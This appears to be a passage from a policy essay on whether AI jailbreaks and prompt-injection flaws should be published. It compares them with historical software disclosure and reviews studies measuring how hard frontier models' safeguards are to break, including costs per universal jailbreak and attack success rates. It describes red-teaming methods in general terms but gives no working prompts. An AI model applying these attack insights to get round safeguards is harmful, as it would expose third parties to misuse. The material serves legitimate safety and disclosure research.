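| Microsoft, 1999–2004 | Yes, for each flaw | Customers, and bystanders when worms spread | Business customers, who had a free rival to IIS | Microsoft's own ratings | No credit for publishing early | Testing, installing and restarting |
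| Oracle, 2004–2006 | Yes, when Oracle fixed the cause | Customers | Customers, but few could leave easily | Oracle's own table, from 2005 | A request to take advisories down | Four to five hours of work per patch |
| Cisco, 2005 | Yes, already released | Customers | Unclear | None used in the dispute | A lawsuit and an FBI investigation | Upgrading routers |
| Automated jailbreaks, 2023 | No | Mostly third parties | Nobody in particular | None | A closed account | No specific fix announced |
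| ChatGPT's training data, 2023 | Only for one way of triggering the leak | People whose text or details leaked | Copyright owners, in court | None | A closed account | None reported |
| Copying part of a model, 2024 | Partly; the attack became more expensive | OpenAI and Google | OpenAI and Google themselves | None | Low, because OpenAI gave permission | Loss of a combination of settings |
| Coding agents, 2025 | Yes for what the agent does, no for what it believes | Users | Users who heard of the flaw | Software ratings, for some flaws | Reports closed as out of scope | More approvals, fewer connections |
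| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Only for the reported technique | Potentially third parties | The US government | A draft, written afterwards | Low; Amazon was a major investor | More harmless requests blocked |

### Quick fixes and lasting fixes

A software patch helps only the people who install it, as phf and Slammer showed. A company that hosts its own AI model can update it for everyone at once, as Anthropic did when it switched on its new classifier for Fable 5. Unlike with Blaster, attackers had no patch to take apart, but they could keep sending prompts to see what still got through.

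This makes publication less dangerous in one respect. When OpenAI released GPT-4o, Pliny posted a jailbreak within hours. According to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, anyone could paste the prompt into ChatGPT until OpenAI patched it. After that, the prompt was useless to everybody. People who find jailbreaks also have less reason to give a developer 90 days' notice, or to keep the details secret for a month afterwards while users update.

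But blocking a prompt is much easier than blocking the idea behind it. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, built jailbreaks from 67 common techniques, most of which it found in research papers, code collections and online forums. It wrote new prompts instead of copying the published ones because it expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known attacks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The new prompts still broke two of the four leading models it tested.

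Developers can't patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, notes that such copies have no filters run by the developer and that nobody can revoke access to them. A published jailbreak could therefore work on them indefinitely. However, publication may add less harm than this suggests, because people can cheaply retrain an open model to stop refusing, and anyone who has done that doesn't need a jailbreak.

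Open models also limit what safeguards on hosted models can achieve. They trail the best hosted models by only a few months, so an attacker blocked by one company may soon get similar help from an open model. Strong safeguards on hosted models can still give defenders those months to prepare.

### Victims, buyers and finders

When someone broke into an Oracle database, the victim was usually Oracle's customer, who could complain or buy something else next time. A hospital attacked with a jailbroken model may never have been a customer of the model's developer. Ben Liddicott's objection to Schneier, that buyers will pay less for a product that exposes them to break-ins, is therefore weak for AI models, and some buyers might even prefer a model that refuses less.

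Prompt injection is closer to the software cases because the user is the victim. A company that loses its passwords through a coding agent has a good reason to change agents, so publication might put more pressure on developers over prompt injection than over jailbreaks. Rehberger's series offers only mixed support for this, since half the companies had fixed their flaws.

Governments can punish delay even when customers won't, as the US government showed in June 2026. They can also do it less abruptly, through their purchasing. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard for safeguards, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems. A vendor that failed to meet the standard would lose a sale but would not have to switch off its product.

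An agreed scale for how serious jailbreaks are would help. Software companies rate the severity of flaws with CVSS, but AI developers have only Anthropic's draft scale. Researchers also measure safeguards in different units, including hours of expert work, dollars and percentages of successful attempts, so two accurate reports about the same model can give opposite impressions of its safeguards.

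Finders also face a different threat. Cisco had to go to court to stop Lynn, a widely publicized move, but an AI developer can close an account without any publicity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists repeated attempts to link exploits together among the reasons the company may restrict or ban a user, and an honest tester might well make such attempts. Safe harbor would protect that tester, but *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36 percent of the 264 companies it examined had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 18 percent explicitly mentioned risks related to AI.

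The fixes also affect ordinary users differently. An Oracle patch took an administrator half a day, and the database could then do everything it had done before. A stricter classifier inconveniences some users every day. OpenAI estimates that the hacking safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model in July 2026, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones. It admits that they also hinder harmless users, who can retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

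Anthropic goes further with Fable 5, whose classifiers are meant to block both penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to try to break into its systems, and searching for flaws to earn a bounty. Anthropic plans to block this work until it has better ways to tell who is asking. Some of the people who lose access report flaws to software vendors.

### Publishing a flaw that nobody can fix

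In the economists' model of vendor delay, publication is useful because it makes the vendor finish a patch sooner, which ends the losses. If no patch is possible, publication may embarrass the developer and make it work very hard, but the losses continue. With the figures from the earlier example, victims lose 1 a day while few people know about the flaw and 4 a day once it is public. Over 90 days, they lose 90 if the flaw is kept secret and 360 if it is published immediately.

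Most jailbreaks fall somewhere between this case and an ordinary software flaw, because the developer can block the particular prompt. If the developer ignores a private report but blocks the prompt within five days of publication, the harm over those five days is 20. The outcome depends on what readers do with the idea behind the prompt during the other 85 days.

If nobody finds another version, the losses stop at 20, and publication has saved 70. If readers make new versions that cost 2 a day, the total comes to 190, more than twice the cost of secrecy. The two policies break even when the remaining losses are about 0.8 a day. Publication therefore helps only if the block leaves attackers noticeably worse off than they were before anyone published, which is a lot to ask when every reader has just learned how the attack works. (All these figures are invented.)

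The developer also feels little of this loss if the victims are strangers, so it has less reason to hurry even with the block.

However, the model covers only one flaw and one patch. Years of public jailbreaks might persuade a developer to build better safeguards in general, and that improvement could outweigh a good deal of short-term harm. To judge this, we need to know whether safeguards have improved and, if so, why.

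### Have safeguards become harder to break?

The best-known evidence comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 leading systems since 2023. The report compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for requests related to biological weapons on the first model, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on the second. An already public method worked on the first model, but the expert had to invent a new one for the second.

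Two models are a small sample, and the institute did not name them. It chose biological misuse, one of the areas developers defend most heavily, and it says progress elsewhere has been much more limited. It also found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. These jailbreaks did not make the models noticeably less accurate, so an attacker who found one would get nearly the full benefit of the model.

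Later results for hacking are less impressive. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in 2026 the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. While OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the ones it received, but the institute expects more testing to turn up similar ones.

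These times don't show that progress has stopped. Hacking is harder to police than biology because so many legitimate programmers ask similar questions. The GPT-5.6 testers could also see how OpenAI's classifiers labeled each attempt and read the reasoning of the system that monitored the model, which attackers can't do.

FAR.AI measured how much it costs to get past a model's safeguards. In July 2026 its program tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each of four models. FAR.AI counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking. The program found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using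 the same method would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one, if one exists.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the British testers kept finding them. The results may differ because FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, while the British testers could learn from each attempt. Before releasing the model, OpenAI also blocked the jailbreaks that the British testers had reported. The $14,000 figure is therefore best read as the cost of one fairly simple kind of search, and a skilled attacker might spend less.

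A third study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), used attacks that do adapt. Franco sent 7,826 harmful requests to three Anthropic models, using two automated methods on each. Five AI models from different companies evaluated the answers, and Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four judged the answer harmful. The attacks succeeded in 2.72 percent of attempts on Fable 5 and 5.76 percent on the older Claude Opus 4.8. The rate was highest on the newest model, Fable 5.1, at 8.19 percent.

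Fixed disguises, such as writing a request in code, had almost stopped working. They succeeded at most 0.2 percent of the time in about 47,000 attempts on each of the two older models. (Franco did not try them on Fable 5.1.)

The percentages are hard to compare directly across models. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may have made it look weaker than it was. Fable 5 returned an answer to only 56 percent of the prompts, compared with 76 percent for Fable 5.1 and 91 percent for Opus 4.8. Part of Fable 5's good result came from these unanswered prompts, since they couldn't produce harmful answers. Franco's tests also did not include all the filters and monitoring that a company might use around a model.

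Percentages from different years are even harder to compare. Claude 2 complied with about 2 percent of the harmful requests that Zou and colleagues tested in 2023, which is lower than any of Franco's pooled figures. This doesn't show that Claude 2 was safer, because the attacks had improved a great deal by 2026. The institute's hours are also hard to compare across years, because experts learn too. If anything, the fortyfold increase understates how much the safeguards improved.

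The evidence shows that some developers have made real progress against some kinds of misuse. Old, easy tricks work poorly on the best-defended models. Patient experts still get past their safeguards, and in July 2026 a customer could choose a leading model whose safeguards cost less than $60 to break.

### What made them improve?

Publicity is a weak explanation for the differences between companies' safeguards. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* credits Pliny with breaking every leading model, so OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all had plenty of publicity. If public jailbreaks were enough to make a developer build strong safeguards, we would not expect FAR.AI to have found a hundredfold difference between their products.

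The UK institute found that strong safeguards depend mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into them. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team of mock attackers, also attributes the progress to investment.

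The timing fits that explanation. Anthropic added its classifiers to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI put several layers of protection around ChatGPT Agent that July. Both companies then improved these protections for about a year before FAR.AI's test. They concentrated on biological weapons and hacking, which their own safety policies treat as the most serious dangers. A company worried mainly about embarrassing screenshots would probably have spread its effort more widely.

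This doesn't explain why some companies invested more than others. Public jailbreaks may have helped people inside those companies argue for money, as 8LGM's threat helped Lubkin at SCO. Nobody at an AI developer has published an account like Lubkin's, so we can't tell whether they did.

Private testing has the best record of producing specific fixes. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker control a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. British testers found more than a dozen weaknesses in the biological safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which also led to fixes. OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 and found one that initially succeeded on 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks. After OpenAI strengthened its defenses, that jailbreak succeeded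 on none of them.

None of these testers had to publish a jailbreak to get OpenAI to act. But private testing depends on the developer's cooperation. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the UK AI Security Institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Those are the two companies whose models held up in FAR.AI's test. The testing may have made their models safer, or companies that already cared about safeguards may have been more willing to invite testers. Probably both are true. Davies says the team has worked with most of the leading developers, so inviting testers does not guarantee strong safeguards.

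A company can also withdraw its cooperation. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the institute did not get to test a new model, apparently Claude Mythos 5.1, before its release, although earlier findings had led Anthropic to change its defenses. Fable 5.1 uses the same underlying model and did worst in Franco's study. The missed testing may not explain that result, because Franco tested all kinds of harmful requests, while the institute concentrates on a few very dangerous ones.

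Government pressure best explains one change, the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June 2026. The order can't explain the 2025 improvements, which came before it, but government pressure may have contributed indirectly, since companies could see that governments were interested and the most successful private testers work for governments. The best explanation for most of the progress is that a few developers decided to invest in safeguards and let skilled outsiders attack those safeguards. Publication probably contributed by showing everyone what the attacks looked like.

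### The argument for publishing jailbreaks

Pliny publishes jailbreaks on principle and turned down a challenge from Anthropic to break its safeguards. Pliny also leads a group of 28 hackers that Latent Space describes as devoted to "radical transparency".

A good argument supports this position, even if it isn't Pliny's own. In a private test, the developer often decides who may take part and what the public hears afterwards. Software vendors had a similar advantage before 1993. Anyone can check a published jailbreak, so the developer has to answer it in front of customers, reporters and officials and can't just close the report as out of scope.

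Secrecy may also protect less than developers suppose. FAR.AI says that anyone could find the parts of some of its successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes of searching. If attackers can do that, secrecy mainly keeps the information from customers and officials, who then overestimate how safe a model is. If the developer can block a published prompt for all users within a day, attackers also have little time to use it.

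Transluce takes a more moderate view. It usually gives developers notice of serious flaws, but one stated purpose of its policy is to preserve its freedom to publish so that developers have a reason to fix flaws, much as Schneier wanted.

The argument for disclosure is strongest for prompt injection. A user who learns that a coding agent follows instructions in strangers' bug reports can stop giving it bug reports, or at least remove its access to passwords. Vendors can often limit the damage too, so there is no obvious reason to treat these flaws differently from ordinary software flaws once a reasonable deadline has passed.

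### The argument against publishing them

*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards hold up over long conversations, withheld the prompts that had worked. It argues that the exact wording could help attackers more than researchers, who can request it privately. It didn't warn the developers either, because the general methods were already well known. Not warning them is harder to defend, because a developer that knew the methods could still have used the exact prompts to test its filters.

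Barton-Cooper and Gleave make a more practical case for private reporting. If they are right that companies can usually fix the jailbreaks they hear about, publishing a jailbreak before reporting it puts other people at risk for little gain. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute have also backed programs that reward people for reporting such flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

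Pressure on one company can also endanger the customers of others. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about disclosure, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". 8LGM could put pressure on SCO alone by naming its login program. Someone who posts a jailbreak to embarrass OpenAI may be giving attackers a method that also works on several other companies' models, including some whose developers have fewer people to respond.

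The most serious objection is that the potential victims can't use the warning. When eEye published its web server flaw, an administrator could switch off the feature that day. A person whom a terrorist might poison can't use a published prompt to protect themselves. Publishing a jailbreak therefore lacks one of the main benefits that Schneier claimed for full disclosure, and its only remaining benefit is the pressure it puts on the developer.

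Researchers can put pressure on AI developers without publishing the jailbreak prompt. FAR.AI ranked the four models in public, removed the operational details from its report and gave the companies a full copy in advance. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, can therefore argue for private reporting and still embarrass developers whose safeguards are weak. A ranking also helps with Anderson's used-car problem, in which buyers can't tell secure products from insecure ones.

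For jailbreaks that could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, publishing test results without the prompts seems better than posting the jailbreaks. It gives attackers much less, though they could still use a ranking to choose which model to try first. It also depends on people trusting the tester. FAR.AI has a laboratory and a published method, but AI developers may dismiss an unknown finder's result as theoretical, as software vendors did with reported flaws in the 1990s. Such a finder needs somebody like the UK institute to confirm the jailbreak privately.

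There is also no proof that a ranking will make the weaker developers spend more. FAR.AI plans to test each major new model and publish the results, so later editions should show whether xAI and Google catch up.
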